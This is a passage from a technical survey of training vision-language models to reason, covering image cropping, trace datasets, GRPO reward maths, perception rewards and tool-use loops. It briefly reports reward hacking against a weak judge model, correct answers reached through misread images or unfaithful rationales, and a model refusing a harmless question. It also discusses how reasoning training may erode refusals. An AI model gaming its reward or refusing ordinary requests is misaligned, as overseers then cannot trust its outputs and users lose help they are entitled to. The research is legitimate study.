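|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.443 | 0.044 | 0.534 |
| Random box | 0.453 | 0.146 | 0.683 |
| Centre of the image | 0.490 | 0.205 | 0.609 |
| Box predicted by the model | 0.550 | 0.341 | 0.556 |
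| Correct box | 0.752 | 0.633 | 0.577 |

On average, a random box helped very little, so the extra image vectors alone do not explain the improvement. The predicted boxes achieved about a third of the gain from the correct ones. For documents, the correct boxes set a generous upper limit because Shao and colleagues drew them around the words that match the answer, so the crop removes most of the other text the model might confuse with it. For birds, a random box beat the correct one by more than 0.1, and it is unclear why.

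Much of the benefit on receipts probably came from restoring lost resolution, because a whole receipt shrunk to 224 pixels is hard to read. *VisReason* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a newer model that accepts larger images, scored 0.987 on the same receipt dataset without cropping.

### VisReason: several rounds of looking

VisReason extends the single crop to a sequence. At step t, the model produces an action with two parts:

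a_t = (r_t, b_t+1)

Here r_t is a piece of written reasoning and b_t+1 is the box for the next region. The first box, b_0, is the whole image. A program crops the image to each new box and adds the resulting image vectors to the context, so the model chooses its next action from a distribution that depends on everything so far:

a_t ~ P_θ( · | Q, a_0 … a_t−1, V(crop(I, b_0)) … V(crop(I, b_t)))

V stands for the image encoder. To find a small sign in a street scene, the model might first choose the shopfront, then the area above the door, and then read the sign.

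Li and colleagues built 489,000 such examples from the questions in Visual CoT. For each round, GPT-4.1-nano produced a short description, a box and a rationale. A program adjusted every box to contain the known correct region. It stopped after three rounds, or earlier if the box was no more than twice that region's area, and it skipped zooming when the object already filled a large part of the picture. For 165,000 of the examples, a stronger model, GPT-4.1-mini, also received estimates of which objects were nearer to the camera.

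They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B on this data and then tested the same weights in two ways.

| Model and way of answering | Documents and text | Birds | Spatial relations | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, direct | 0.920 | 0.681 | 0.598 | 0.770 |
| Fine-tuned, several rounds | 0.892 | 0.831 | 0.722 | 0.802 |
| Fine-tuned, direct | 0.916 | 0.709 | 0.599 | 0.769 |

When the fine-tuned model answered directly, it performed almost the same as the original, so nearly all of the improvement came from producing the trace and looking at the crops. Running the same comparison on harmful requests, with the original model, the fine-tuned model answering directly, and the fine-tuned model using the trace, would separate the effect of reasoning training on refusals from the effect of the trace.

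The lower score on documents has two likely causes. Li and colleagues attribute most of it to long responses in a test that expects short answers. They also found that close-up crops can leave out a page's layout, which a reader may need to understand a table or form.

A wrong first box can also cause later steps to fail. If the model zooms in on the wrong shopfront, it takes every later crop from there, and the training data contains no examples of zooming back out. In later systems, the model learns when and where to crop through reinforcement learning.

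### More traces or better ones?

The largest open collections of 2026 contain more than a million reasoning traces, but their creators' experiments suggest that a small, well-chosen subset provides most of the benefit of training. For *MMFineReason*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) started with 2.3 million questions and had Qwen3-VL-235B-A22B-Thinking, a large reasoning model, write a trace for each. They removed about 1.2% for bad format or length, deleted or regenerated traces that repeated long phrases, and dropped roughly 20% because the final answer was wrong. The remaining 1.8 million traces average 2,910 tokens, and nearly 80% are about mathematics.

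Fine-tuning Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct on this set raised its average over 14 benchmarks from 67.6 to 75.0, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 75.7. When Lin and colleagues fine-tuned the same model on two earlier collections, HoneyBee with 2.5 million examples and MMR1 with 1.6 million, it scored 65.1 and 67.4 respectively. Both scores are lower than the model's score before fine-tuning, so training on a large collection of traces can make an already strong model worse.

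The researchers also selected the hardest 7% of their questions, which a 4-billion-parameter reasoning model had failed in all four attempts. Training on these 123,000 examples raised the score to 73.3, achieving most of the gain from the full dataset. In another test, they trained on one source at a time, with traces from the same teacher. Training on only 814 mathematics examples gave a score of 70.98 on reasoning tasks, compared with 73.60 for a source with about 1.5 million examples. They hypothesize that the student already has most of the necessary knowledge and learns from the traces how to lay out a solution. If so, a small amount of data might also be enough to change how a model begins its response to a harmful request.

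Choosing training traces by difficulty has worked better than choosing them by a model's grade for quality. *OmniThoughtVis* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used a fast model to grade traces from 1 to 5 for difficulty and for quality, then compared training on about 100,000 traces chosen in different ways. Random choice gave a score of 0.309, choosing only traces with the top quality grade gave 0.295, and choosing difficult ones gave 0.316. The differences are small, but the quality grade was of little use because 91.5% of the traces had received the top mark.

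In *MMVistaReason*, a project from October with some of the same researchers as MMFineReason, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2026) chose the teacher for each question by difficulty. They discarded every question that a 4-billion-parameter model solved in any of four attempts. Qwen3.5-9B tried the rest, a 27-billion-parameter model tried those the 9B model could not solve, and a 122-billion-parameter model tried what remained. The first teacher to succeed supplied the trace. The 9B model supplied 355,000 traces, the 27B model 124,000 and the 122B model 49,000, for a total of 528,000.

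The best selection of traces depended on the size of the student. A 9B student scored 72.3 whether it trained on the 27B teacher's 124,000 traces or on all 528,000. The 2B and 4B students did better with the full mixture than with the hardest 49,000, which suggests that they could not learn from reasoning so far above their level. These subsets also differ in size, teacher and subject, so difficulty may not fully explain the results.

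Choosing among several correct traces for the same question mattered much less. MMVistaReason keeps the trace that leads the teacher to assign the highest probability to the correct answer. This added 0.29 points for the 4B student and 0.24 for the 9B student compared with picking a correct trace at random. Picking the longest correct trace was less reliable, although it helped on some tasks with many steps.

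### How imitation goes wrong

A filter that checks only the final answer lets through traces that reach the right answer by luck. A teacher that guesses at random on a question with four options has a 68% chance of being right at least once in four attempts. MMVistaReason reduces this risk by having a 27B model also judge whether the reasoning is consistent, but that model can misread an image too. Selecting hard questions probably makes the problem worse, since guesses make up a larger share of correct answers when real solutions are rare.

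In the audit of VisReason, people checked 2,200 examples and found the answer consistent in 99.1%, but judged the rationale faithful in only 86.5%. The faithfulness rating applies to the training text and does not measure what determined a model's answer. At least one example in eight therefore has an acceptable answer after a rationale that the auditors rejected. A student trained on these examples learns the faulty explanation along with the answer, because the loss rewards both.

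One remedy is to correct the trace. *Seeing Through the Chain* (2026) has a model write its own traces, then prompts a stronger one, Qwen3-VL-30B-Instruct, to change only what contradicts the image. The corrected traces serve as the preferred examples in preference training. This addresses errors that checking the final answer would miss, but it depends on the stronger model interpreting the image correctly.

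A student model can also learn the form of careful reasoning without getting better at perceiving images. This would explain why LLaVA-CoT improved so much in mathematics and so little in fine-grained perception. MMVistaReason's fine-tuning produced a milder version of this pattern, raising the 4B model's score on MathVerse, a test of mathematics with diagrams, from 66.3 to 78.3 but lowering its score on RealWorldQA, which uses ordinary photographs, from 75.2 to 73.9. Counting and locating items on a computer screen did improve, so the training can help with some visual skills, but a longer and more orderly description of a photograph is not by itself evidence that the model has perceived it more accurately.

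Finally, the student model trains on the teacher's steps but has to continue from its own when it answers. VisCoT trains with correct boxes but answers using its predicted ones, which lowered its score by 0.2 points on the 0-to-1 scale. Multimodal-CoT's answering model had the same weakness. Fine-tuning on correct traces gives a model few examples of noticing a mistake and recovering from it, and filtering can remove even those. Yue and colleagues deleted traces with abrupt self-corrections because these often came with malformed or unreliable reasoning.

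### What happens to refusals in the data

LLaVA-CoT's filter was designed to delete refusals, including statements that the teacher could not recognise a particular person. That is reasonable for questions about charts and wine prices, where a refusal is just a missing answer. Xu and colleagues show the original Llama model refusing a harmless question because it interpreted the phrase "the person is gonna cry" as a sign that the user might self-harm. Training without refusals may reduce such errors, but it gives the student no examples of when declining is right.

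The answer check in MMFineReason and MMVistaReason also removes refusals, though it isn't aimed at them, because a refusal does not match a reference answer. Visual CoT and VisReason take their questions from ordinary image datasets and give each one an answer. OmniThoughtVis does not compare traces with reference answers, so some of its teacher's refusals may remain in its data, but they would be refusals of ordinary questions. None of these six projects describes adding harmful requests paired with refusals, as developers do when they write traces specifically for safety.

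Lee and colleagues' experiment with filtered data showed that leaving out harmful material does not fully protect a model's refusals. Training on traces could add to the problem by changing the start of the response, where shallow refusal training has most of its effect. LLaVA-CoT learns to open every response with a summary of how it will solve the problem, and a model that has written "To solve the problem, I will" has already begun to comply. The caption that follows, however, might make the model more likely to refuse when a photograph is harmful.

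## Rewarding correct answers with reinforcement learning

Supervised fine-tuning needs a written trace for every question. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the method behind DeepSeek-R1, needs only a checkable answer, because the model writes its own traces. *RLVR without Ineffective Samples* (2026) states the goal as maximising the expected reward, which for a question about an image is:

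max_θ E[ r(Q, Y) ], with Y drawn from P_θ( · | I, Q)

As before, I is the image and Q is the question, but Y is now a response that the model writes itself. The reward r is usually 1 if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise.

### Learning from a group of attempts

Much of the work on images uses group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for text. An older method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains a second model of similar size to estimate how much reward to expect at each point in a response. GRPO does without the second model and compares several responses to the same question:

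1. The model writes a group of G responses, often 8 or 16.
2. A program extracts each final answer, compares it with the known one and assigns a reward r_i.
3. Each response receives an advantage, which measures how much better or worse it did than the group average:

A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r)

4. Training raises the probability of the tokens in responses with a positive advantage and lowers it for those with a negative one.

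Suppose the model makes eight attempts to find the length of a side in a geometry diagram and gets three right. The mean reward is 3/8 = 0.375, and the standard deviation is √(0.375 × 0.625) ≈ 0.484. Each correct attempt has an advantage of (1 − 0.375) / 0.484 ≈ +1.29, and each wrong one has (0 − 0.375) / 0.484 ≈ −0.77. If only one attempt had been right, its advantage would have been +2.65, so a rare success has a larger effect than a common one.

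The full objective limits how far the model can move in one update:

J(θ) = average of [ min( ρ_i,t · A_i , clip(ρ_i,t , 1 − ε , 1 + ε) · A_i ) − β · KL(P_θ ‖ P_ref) ]

The objective averages over the tokens t of each response and then over the responses i. The ratio ρ_i,t is a token's current probability divided by its probability when the model wrote the response. The clip function keeps this ratio within ε of 1. If ε is 0.2, raising the probability of a token in a correct response by more than 20% brings no further benefit. The KL term measures how far the model has drifted from a fixed reference copy, and β sets the strength of the penalty for drifting.

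If all eight answers are right, or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero, so the model learns nothing about which traces are better. This is common on easy questions: when a model answers a question correctly 90% of the time, about 43% of its groups of eight will be entirely correct. Meng, Du and colleagues (2025) removed such groups during training in *MM-Eureka*. Without this filter, accuracy rose at first and then fell almost to zero.

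Groups with no correct answer also limit what a model can learn. Meng and colleagues sampled eight responses from a 32-billion-parameter model to each problem in a mathematics test, before and after training. Training mostly made the model more reliable on problems it had already solved at least once, and the number of problems with no correct response hardly changed.

Most early recipes add a format reward to the accuracy reward. In MM-Eureka, a correct answer earns 1, and putting the reasoning and the answer inside the required tags earns 0.5. Once every response in a group follows the format, the 0.5 raises each reward and the group's mean equally, so it no longer affects the advantages.

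The accuracy reward works only for answers that a program can check, so the training data consists largely of mathematics, counting, multiple-choice questions and tasks such as drawing a box around an object. Meng and colleagues kept only fill-in-the-blank problems for training, because multiple-choice answers are easier to guess. A refusal receives no accuracy reward because it contains no answer to match.

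### Three early recipes

Later safety studies test several reasoning models from early 2025, including R1-Onevision, MM-Eureka and LMM-R1. All three start from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL but went through different stages of training.

| Model | Fine-tuning on traces | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Onevision-7B | 155,000 traces | GRPO on 10,000 questions about images |
| MM-Eureka-7B | None | GRPO on 15,616 school mathematics problems with images |
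| MM-Eureka-32B | None | GRPO on the same problems, then on about 2,000 geometry problems |
| LMM-R1 (3B) | None | PPO on 40,000 text-only mathematics problems, then on 65,000 questions with images |

In *R1-Onevision*, Yang, He and colleagues (2025) trained a model on reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1, which cannot read images. They used GPT-4o and other tools to turn each image into text, such as a table for a chart or a list of objects with coordinates for a photograph. DeepSeek-R1 then reasoned from this text and was instructed to write as if it were looking at the image. A further step replaced phrases like "based on the caption" with ones like "the image shows". R1-Onevision therefore learned to describe looking at images by training on traces from a model that had received only text. GPT-4o removed inaccurate traces, but this does not make the descriptions of looking any more faithful.

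The table below gives the scores each project reported before and after training. MathVista covers a wide range of mathematical and visual questions, MathVerse tests mathematics with diagrams, and MathVision uses competition problems.

| Model | MathVista | MathVerse | MathVision |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Onevision-7B | 63.7 → 64.1 | 43.6 → 46.4 | 25.4 → 29.9 |
| MM-Eureka-7B | 68.2 → 73.0 | 47.9 → 50.3 | 25.4 → 26.9 |
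| MM-Eureka-32B | 71.7 → 74.8 | 49.9 → 56.5 | 40.1 → 34.4 |
| LMM-R1 (3B) | 60.7 → 63.2 | 34.6 → 41.6 | 23.6 → 26.4 |

These gains are now of historical interest, and some are uncertain. R1-Onevision-7B and MM-Eureka-7B started from the same model, but the MathVista scores reported for that model differ by 4.5 points, so the test set-ups must have differed. MM-Eureka-32B's gain on MathVista almost disappears when measured from the starting model's official score of 74.7 rather than the 71.7 that Meng and colleagues measured.

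R1-Onevision's 4.5-point gain on MathVision was measured on a subset of 304 questions, so it amounts to about 14 questions. When Meng and colleagues tested the model on MathVision, it scored 23.5, below its starting model. *Perception-R1* (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) lists lower scores for R1-Onevision than for its starting model on seven of eight benchmarks. If R1-Onevision turns out to refuse less often, it may therefore have become less safe without reasoning much better.

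Differences between the training recipes can help explain a change in refusals. R1-Onevision was trained to imitate reasoning traces before reinforcement learning, while MM-Eureka-7B skipped that stage. If R1-Onevision refused less often than Qwen2.5-VL-7B and MM-Eureka-7B did not, the imitation stage would be a more likely cause than reinforcement learning. The two projects also used different data, so this would not be conclusive.

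Meng and colleagues compared imitation with reinforcement learning more directly, using the same mathematics problems for both. On a test of school mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 53.5 before training, 57.1 after imitating worked solutions and 64.5 after reinforcement learning. Its physics score rose by 10.8 points, although the training data contained only mathematics. But the 32B model's score on MathVista's geometry problems fell from 74.0 to 56.7 after the first stage of training, and extra geometry training raised it only to 70.2.

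*LMM-R1* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2025) is based on the idea that a small model should learn to reason in text before it reasons about images. It compares starting with text-only problems to starting with image questions. Training on text first raised the model's average on five image benchmarks from 36.1 to 39.4, and further training on images raised it to 41.0. The model trained directly on images reached 38.7, but its average on two text benchmarks fell from 46.9 to 44.5. Its responses also shrank from about 150 tokens to fewer than 80, because it learned to name what it saw and answer with little reasoning. Rewarding correct answers doesn't necessarily produce long traces, so models trained this way aren't always useful for testing how trace length affects refusals.

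The text stage of training lowered the score from 28.4 to 25.0 on the version of MathVerse where the whole problem appears inside the image. Further training on geometry problems with images raised it to 36.7. Training the original model on the same geometry problems gave a score of 27.0, so the model needed both stages to do well.

It is less clear whether imitation should come before reinforcement learning. R1-Onevision scored 29.9 on MathVision with both stages and 28.0 with reinforcement learning alone, a difference of about six questions. *VisionThink* (2025) reports the opposite. Its developers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL on 2,000 or 8,000 examples before reinforcement learning, and both versions scored below a model trained with reinforcement learning alone. They attribute this to their examples being less varied than Alibaba's original fine-tuning data. Imitation is therefore more likely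 to help if the traces are varied.

### Correct answers from misread images

The main weakness of an accuracy reward is that it does not distinguish errors of perception from errors of reasoning. GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage. In the geometry example, if a model reads the diagram correctly but then makes an arithmetic mistake, even the tokens for the correct reading receive −0.77. The tokens for a misreading receive +1.29 if the model goes on to guess the right answer.

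In one geometry problem from Xiao and colleagues, Qwen2.5-VL-7B referred to a right triangle that was not in the diagram but still guessed the correct answer. After training with accuracy and format rewards, it answered correctly again but referred to a line that did not exist.

Perception errors also account for most of the wrong answers that remain after this training. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Perception-Aware Policy Optimization for Multimodal Reasoning*, trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B with GRPO and examined 200 of its errors by hand. They attributed 67% to misreading the image, such as by assigning the label x to the wrong side of a figure. In a similar check of two 7-billion-parameter models, Xiao and colleagues attributed between 68% and 78% of errors to perception, depending on the model and benchmark.

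The share of errors that come from perception rises when reasoning errors become rarer, so a high share does not show that training failed to improve perception. Xiao and colleagues therefore compared each trained model with its original version on the same 50 problems. They counted the problems where only one of the two versions had read the image correctly. There were six such problems for each model, split 1 to 5 for Qwen2-VL-7B and 2 to 4 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Neither difference was statistically significant (p = 0.22 and p = 0.69). With only six problems, the result could have been significant only if all six had favored the same version. The results are consistent with no improvement in perception, but the test could easily have missed a moderate one.

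Training on answers alone can also make a model's reasoning trace less likely to support its conclusion. Jia, Zhang and Jiang (2026) found in *Prioritizing the Best* that such training made models more likely to reach a correct answer after incomplete reasoning, or after statements that contradicted the answer.

One possible remedy is to reward each step. *DeepSeekMath* describes a version of GRPO in which a second model scores each step separately, and a token's advantage depends on the scores of its own step and later steps. For questions about images, the second model would also have to check whether each step describes the image correctly.

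### Rewards for reading the image correctly

Xiao and colleagues added a reward for stating the relevant facts in an image. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro solve 2,101 geometry problems and kept the 1,442 that yielded a correct solution and a usable list of facts. A language model extracted the visual facts from each solution, such as "GE = 10" or that two lines are perpendicular. In a manual check, 96% of these facts were accurate.

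During training, a judge model that reads only text checks which facts appear in each response. The perception reward is the share it finds:

r_v = (number of listed facts that the response states correctly) / (number of listed facts)

A response that states three of four facts earns 0.75. The total reward is a weighted sum of the format, accuracy and perception rewards, with a penalty for repetition because the perception reward made the model repeat itself. The perception reward also lets a model learn from a group whose answers are all correct, since some responses may describe the diagram better than others.

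| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | MathVista | MathVerse | MMMU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 68.1 | 47.4 | 37.0 |
| GRPO with accuracy and format rewards | 73.3 | 51.3 | 38.2 |
| Full method without the perception reward | 73.6 | 53.0 | 40.1 |
| Full method without the repetition penalty | 73.6 | 52.6 | 40.6 |
| Full method | 74.2 | 54.3 | 42.4 |
| Fine-tuning on Gemini's 1,442 traces | 67.3 | 39.1 | 35.2 |

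The full method beat ordinary GRPO by 3.0 points on MathVerse. The version without the perception reward was 1.7 points ahead, so the perception reward accounts for only part of the improvement. The fine-tuned model did worse than the original, which is further evidence that a small, narrow set of traces can do harm. In the test on 50 problems, the full method did change perception significantly, with 10 of the 12 problems that differed favouring the trained model (p = 0.04).

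The reward depends heavily on the judge. With a 7-billion-parameter judge, the trained model scored 46.1 on MathVerse, below the original model's 47.4. The perception reward rose quickly and levelled off early in training, which suggests that the model had learned to get high scores from the judge without reading diagrams better, a problem known as reward hacking. Even with a good judge, the formula only counts correct facts from the list, so a response isn't penalized for describing a triangle that isn't in the diagram.

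Wang and colleagues developed a method, PAPO, that needs neither a list of facts nor a judge. It hides a large part of the image, for example 60% of the patches, and measures how much the probability of the response changes:

J_PAPO = J_GRPO + γ · KL( P_θ(Y | I, Q) ‖ P_θ(Y | I_mask, Q) ) − η₁ · H − η₂ · H_mask

I_mask is the partly hidden image. The KL term is close to zero if the model would write nearly the same response without seeing most of the picture, and large if the response depends on the hidden parts. Training favours responses with a large KL term. The term has no upper limit, so a model can increase it indefinitely while its answers get worse. H and H_mask measure how spread out the model's predictions are with the full and the masked image. Penalising both helped prevent this collapse. Hiding patches at random worked better than hiding the most prominent objects.

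Qwen2.5-VL-7B averaged 61.7 with PAPO, compared with 58.8 with GRPO. More than half of that gain came from a single counting test, where the score rose from 73.9 to 89.8. With Qwen3-VL-2B, a newer thinking model, the average rose from 46.8 to 49.3. The largest improvement in the overall average, 17.5%, is relative to a baseline that collapsed late in training with DAPO, a variant of GRPO. In the hand-checked sample, PAPO reduced perception errors by 30.5%.

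PAPO rewards dependence on the image, which is different from reading it correctly. A model that mistakes a north pole for a south pole may depend on the image as much as one that identifies the pole correctly. The accuracy reward has to distinguish the two models, and it can do so only when the mistake changes the answer.

Jia and colleagues instead had a judge compare all the correct responses to a question together and give more of the reward to those with better reasoning. Ordinary reward models helped early in training but became less useful as the model's responses changed. Judging each response separately with a generative model gave better results, but it took a lot of computation and was sometimes unstable. Comparing the responses together worked best. With this method, a measure of accuracy that accounts for the reliability of the reasoning rose from 47.4% to 54.7%.

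### Qwen3-VL and models built on it

Alibaba combined imitation and reinforcement learning on a larger scale. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* describes the training after the initial stage in this order:

1. **Fine-tuning.** The general set has about 1.2 million examples, one third of them text-only. The thinking versions learn from long traces, split about equally between text questions and questions with images or video.
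2. **Distillation.** Smaller models learn from stronger ones, using only text.
3. **Reinforcement learning for reasoning.** The models practise on about 30,000 checkable questions in mathematics, coding, logic, visual puzzles and locating objects.
4. **General reinforcement learning.** Rules and judge models reward following instructions, helpfulness, factual accuracy and suitable style.

The filters address several weaknesses of the earlier recipes. For the long traces, Alibaba discarded mathematics problems that a text model could solve without the image, and responses that showed clear signs of guessing. Before reinforcement learning, it had a preliminary version of its largest model answer each question with an image 16 times, and dropped the questions that model never got right. It also dropped questions that the model in training got right more than 90% of the time. These last two filters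 leave fewer groups of responses that are all right or all wrong.

Alibaba specified the format for each task in the prompt instead of using a format reward, and penalized answers in a different language from the question. General reinforcement learning also includes tasks that contradict patterns the model has learned, such as counting objects in unusual numbers and reading clocks with complex times. These tasks target cases where the model answers from those patterns. Separate training rewards using image tools.

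The number of questions is small compared with the fine-tuning data. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), Alibaba used even fewer questions, 3,995, to train the text-only Qwen3 models with GRPO, and the largest model's score on the 2024 AIME rose from 70.1 to 85.1 in 170 steps. A short period of reinforcement learning can therefore change a model's behaviour considerably, at least when fine-tuning has prepared it well.

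For safety, Alibaba discarded fine-tuning examples that could produce harmful content, although similar filtering did not preserve refusals in Lee and colleagues' experiment.

The thinking and non-thinking versions of Qwen3-VL have different strengths, as these scores for the largest model and the 8-billion-parameter model show.

| Benchmark | 235B thinking | 235B non-thinking | 8B thinking | 8B non-thinking |
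|---|---|---|---|---|
| MathVision | 74.6 | 66.5 | 62.7 | 53.9 |
| MathVerse | 85.0 | 72.5 | 77.7 | 62.1 |
| MUIRBENCH (several images) | 80.1 | 73.0 | 76.8 | 64.4 |
| RealWorldQA (ordinary photographs) | 81.3 | 79.2 | 73.5 | 71.5 |
| BLINK (visual perception) | 67.1 | 70.7 | 64.7 | 69.1 |
| OCRBench (reading text, out of 1,000) | 875 | 920 | 819 | 896 |
| ODinW-13 (locating objects) | 43.2 | 48.6 | 39.8 | 44.7 |

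At both sizes, the thinking version is much better at mathematics and at questions about several images, but worse at reading text and locating objects. Prompting models to reason in steps had produced a similar pattern, so extensive training has not removed it.

ScienceOne AI (2026), in *S1-VL*, trained Qwen3-VL-32B-Thinking further with two rounds of fine-tuning followed by two rounds of reinforcement learning, first for scientific reasoning and then for reasoning with image tools. Like Alibaba, it used SAPO instead of GRPO. GRPO's clip can remove a token's influence abruptly once the token's probability has changed too much, while SAPO reduces that influence gradually, which makes training more stable. Two organisations have therefore applied fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to S1-VL-32B. If it refused less often than an ordinary Qwen3-VL model, researchers could identify the stage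 responsible by testing refusals after each stage, but not by comparing only the two finished models.

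## Letting the model work on the image while it reasons

Most of the models described so far encode a picture once and then reason about it in words, so they cannot recover details the encoder missed. VisCoT and VisReason could look at a region again, but only by cropping, and they learned where to crop from data with marked regions. Researchers have since tried three broader ways to add new visual material to a reasoning trace. A model can call an operation such as crop, rotate or draw and receive the result as a new image. It can also generate an image itself, or produce latent tokens, which are internal vectors used in place of a rendered image.

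### What a crop recovers

Suppose a photograph is 4,000 pixels wide and includes a street sign with lettering 40 pixels high. If the system shrinks the photograph to a width of 1,000 pixels to fit the model's input, the lettering becomes 10 pixels high. An encoder with 14-pixel patches may then have to represent a whole letter and some of the background in one vector. A 1,000-pixel-wide crop from the original file needs no shrinking, so the lettering stays 40 pixels high and each letter is about three patches tall. If the crop has the same proportions as the photograph, it yields as many vectors as the shrunken version but covers only a sixteenth of the scene. Encoding the whole photograph at full size would take 16 times as many vectors, so cropping saves a lot of computation if the model can find the right place.

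Wu and Xie (2023), in *V\**, developed a search procedure for this. Their system first checks whether the overview is enough to answer the question. If not, it lists the objects it still needs to find, which it learned to do from 100,000 examples where the correct response was to name the missing objects. It then searches for each one:

1. A search model tries to locate the object in the current image. If its confidence is high enough, the search ends.
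2. Otherwise, the model produces a heatmap of where the object might be. If nothing on the map stands out, it uses general knowledge to name a likely place, such as a table for a cup, and makes a heatmap for that place.
3. A program divides the image into four equal parts, choosing the direction of the cuts so that each part stays roughly square, and ranks them by the heatmap.
4. The model repeats the process on the most promising part until it finds the object or the parts become too small.

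The answering model then receives the crops and their coordinates along with the original image.

Wu and Xie also created the V* benchmark, which later projects have used widely. It has 191 photographs, averaging 2,246 by 1,582 pixels, with questions about small details such as an object's colour or which side of another object it is on. People answered 98.95% correctly, GPT-4V answered 54.97%, and guessing would give 35.99%. The search system scored 75.39%, compared with 45.02% for a similar model trained on the same data without search. Replacing the guided search with a standard object detector lowered the score to about 62%. The search took six seconds per object on average and worked less well on diagrams, because its training data showed common objects in natural images.

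### Calling operations in a loop

*V\** supports one fixed procedure. Hu, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Visual Sketchpad*, let the model choose among many operations, using only a prompt. At each step t, the model writes a plan p_t and then some Python code a_t. A program runs the code and returns the result o_t+1, which is often a new image. All of this joins the context c_t for the next step:

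c_t+1 = (c_t, p_t, a_t, o_t+1)

The loop ends when the model gives its answer. In a geometry problem, for instance, the model might plan to add a line parallel to one side, write code that draws the line, and then reason from the new diagram. For photographs, the code can crop and zoom, or call specialist models that detect objects, outline regions or estimate depth.

With these tools, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 66.0% to 80.3% on the V* benchmark and from 71.8% to 83.9% on judging which of two points is nearer to the camera. But GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy on deciding whether a function is odd or even fell from 80.5% to 71.5%. Some of the gains come from the specialist models. A depth map gives GPT-4o information that it could not reliably work out itself, so a better score with the map doesn't mean that GPT-4o perceives depth better.

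Models seem to benefit from choosing operations and reacting to their results. Set-of-Mark, which numbers the regions of an image before the model starts, lowered GPT-4o's score on V* to 49.0%. When the model also received the unmarked image, its score rose slightly above the baseline, to 68.1%. Visprog, an older tool system that writes its whole program in advance, scored 32.4%. Hu and colleagues argue that a model that can inspect each result may notice a failed detection and change its plan. Set-of-Mark was still slightly better on questions about spatial relations, where numbered regions may be enough.

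OpenAI trained its o3 and o4-mini models to use this kind of loop. OpenAI's *Thinking with images* (2025) describes how the models crop, zoom and rotate a user's image as they reason, without separate specialist models. This approach reached 95.7% on the 191 questions in V*, which is close to human accuracy. The models were also trained to reason for longer than earlier ones, so this score does not isolate the effect of the image operations.

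OpenAI listed three weaknesses. The models sometimes made redundant tool calls, which made their reasoning traces very long. They could misread an image even after choosing the right operations. They could also approach the same problem differently on different attempts, sometimes reaching a wrong answer. OpenAI has since removed both models from ChatGPT.

### Rewarding useful calls

OpenAI did not publish its training method, but *DeepEyes* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2025) showed that reinforcement learning alone could produce similar behaviour in an open model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B. After each piece of written reasoning, the model either answers or writes the coordinates of a box in the image. A program returns the crop and the model continues reasoning, for at most six rounds. Training uses GRPO and leaves the tokens of the returned images out of the loss, because the model did not generate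 them.

The reward for a trace τ is:

R(τ) = R_acc(τ) + R_format(τ) + 1[R_acc(τ) > 0] · R_tool(τ)

The first two terms reward a correct answer and the right format. R_tool is a bonus for cropping at least once, and the factor in front of it is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise. Without this condition, a model could get the bonus by making a pointless crop and guessing.

Zheng and colleagues compared this reward with several alternatives on V* and on HR-Bench, a set of questions about very large images.

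| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | V* | HR-Bench 4K | HR-Bench 8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 71.2 | 68.8 | 65.3 |
| Trained to reason in words only | 88.5 | 75.4 | 60.8 |
| Trained with crops, no bonus | 87.4 | 53.4 | 55.4 |
| Trained with crops, bonus for any crop | 87.4 | 72.1 | 71.8 |
| Trained with crops, bonus only if correct | 90.1 | 75.1 | 72.6 |

Reasoning in words scored slightly higher than cropping on the 4K images, although Zheng and colleagues conclude that cropping is better on all three tests. On V*, training the model to reason in words alone produced 17.3 of the 18.9 points gained. Cropping made a large difference only on the 8K images, where it added 11.8 points. This fits the street-sign example, since the largest images lose the most detail when a system shrinks them. Without the bonus, the model soon stopped cropping, but that doesn't explain why it then scored 22 points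 below the words-only version on the 4K images. Something else must also have gone wrong in that run.

For about the first 20 of its 80 training steps, the model cropped clumsily. It then cropped often and more accurately, and after about step 45 it made fewer but well-placed crops. It could also use a rotate tool that it had not practised with. When the researchers described the tool in the prompt, accuracy on randomly rotated text rose from 80.1% to 83.6%.

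However, a model can earn the conditional bonus with a correct answer and a crop even if the crop didn't contribute to the answer. For example, a model that can already read the sign in the overview earns the bonus by cropping any part of the picture. Finding out whether models use their crops requires separate tests.

### Learning to draw

In *V-Thinker*, Qiao, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained the same starting model to write code that draws on the image, such as adding two radii to a circle to reveal an angle. Few existing datasets contain such drawings, so they had GPT-5 invent the problems and write the code for each diagram, the code for the added lines, and the reasoning. A second model checked the answer and the images. If only the answer was wrong, a third model rewrote the question to fit the images. This produced 400,000 examples.

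The model first learned to locate points precisely from another 40,000 examples, then learned to imitate the drawing examples, and finally trained with GRPO. The reward has the same form as in DeepEyes, with a bonus for tool use that is given only when the answer is correct. The GRPO questions included 3,000 that the starting model got wrong with the original diagram but right with the edited one.

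On a benchmark that Qiao and colleagues created, accuracy at drawing to instructions rose from 8.8% to 31.6%. On problems where experts judged that drawing was necessary, accuracy rose from 31.8% to 40.4%. Among general benchmarks, the MathVision score rose from 23.0 to 29.3, but scores on two other tests rose by about one point or less. After imitation alone, the model scored below its starting level on all three, so the gains depended on reinforcement learning. The experiments removed stages of training but not the drawing itself, so they don't measure how much of the MathVision gain came from drawing.

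### Bad examples and a reward that backfired

Imitating traces with image operations introduces new kinds of bad data. According to *S1-VL*, existing datasets often contain repeated crops of the same region, blank or uninformative images, badly formatted calls, and reasoning that does not match the operation. ScienceOne AI started with traces from V-Thinker and a similar project, Thyme, and added some of its own. It then applied six filters. They checked that:

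- the code had a valid format
- the reasoning agreed with the answer
- the new images were not blank
- each image matched the text around it
- the last image contained the evidence needed
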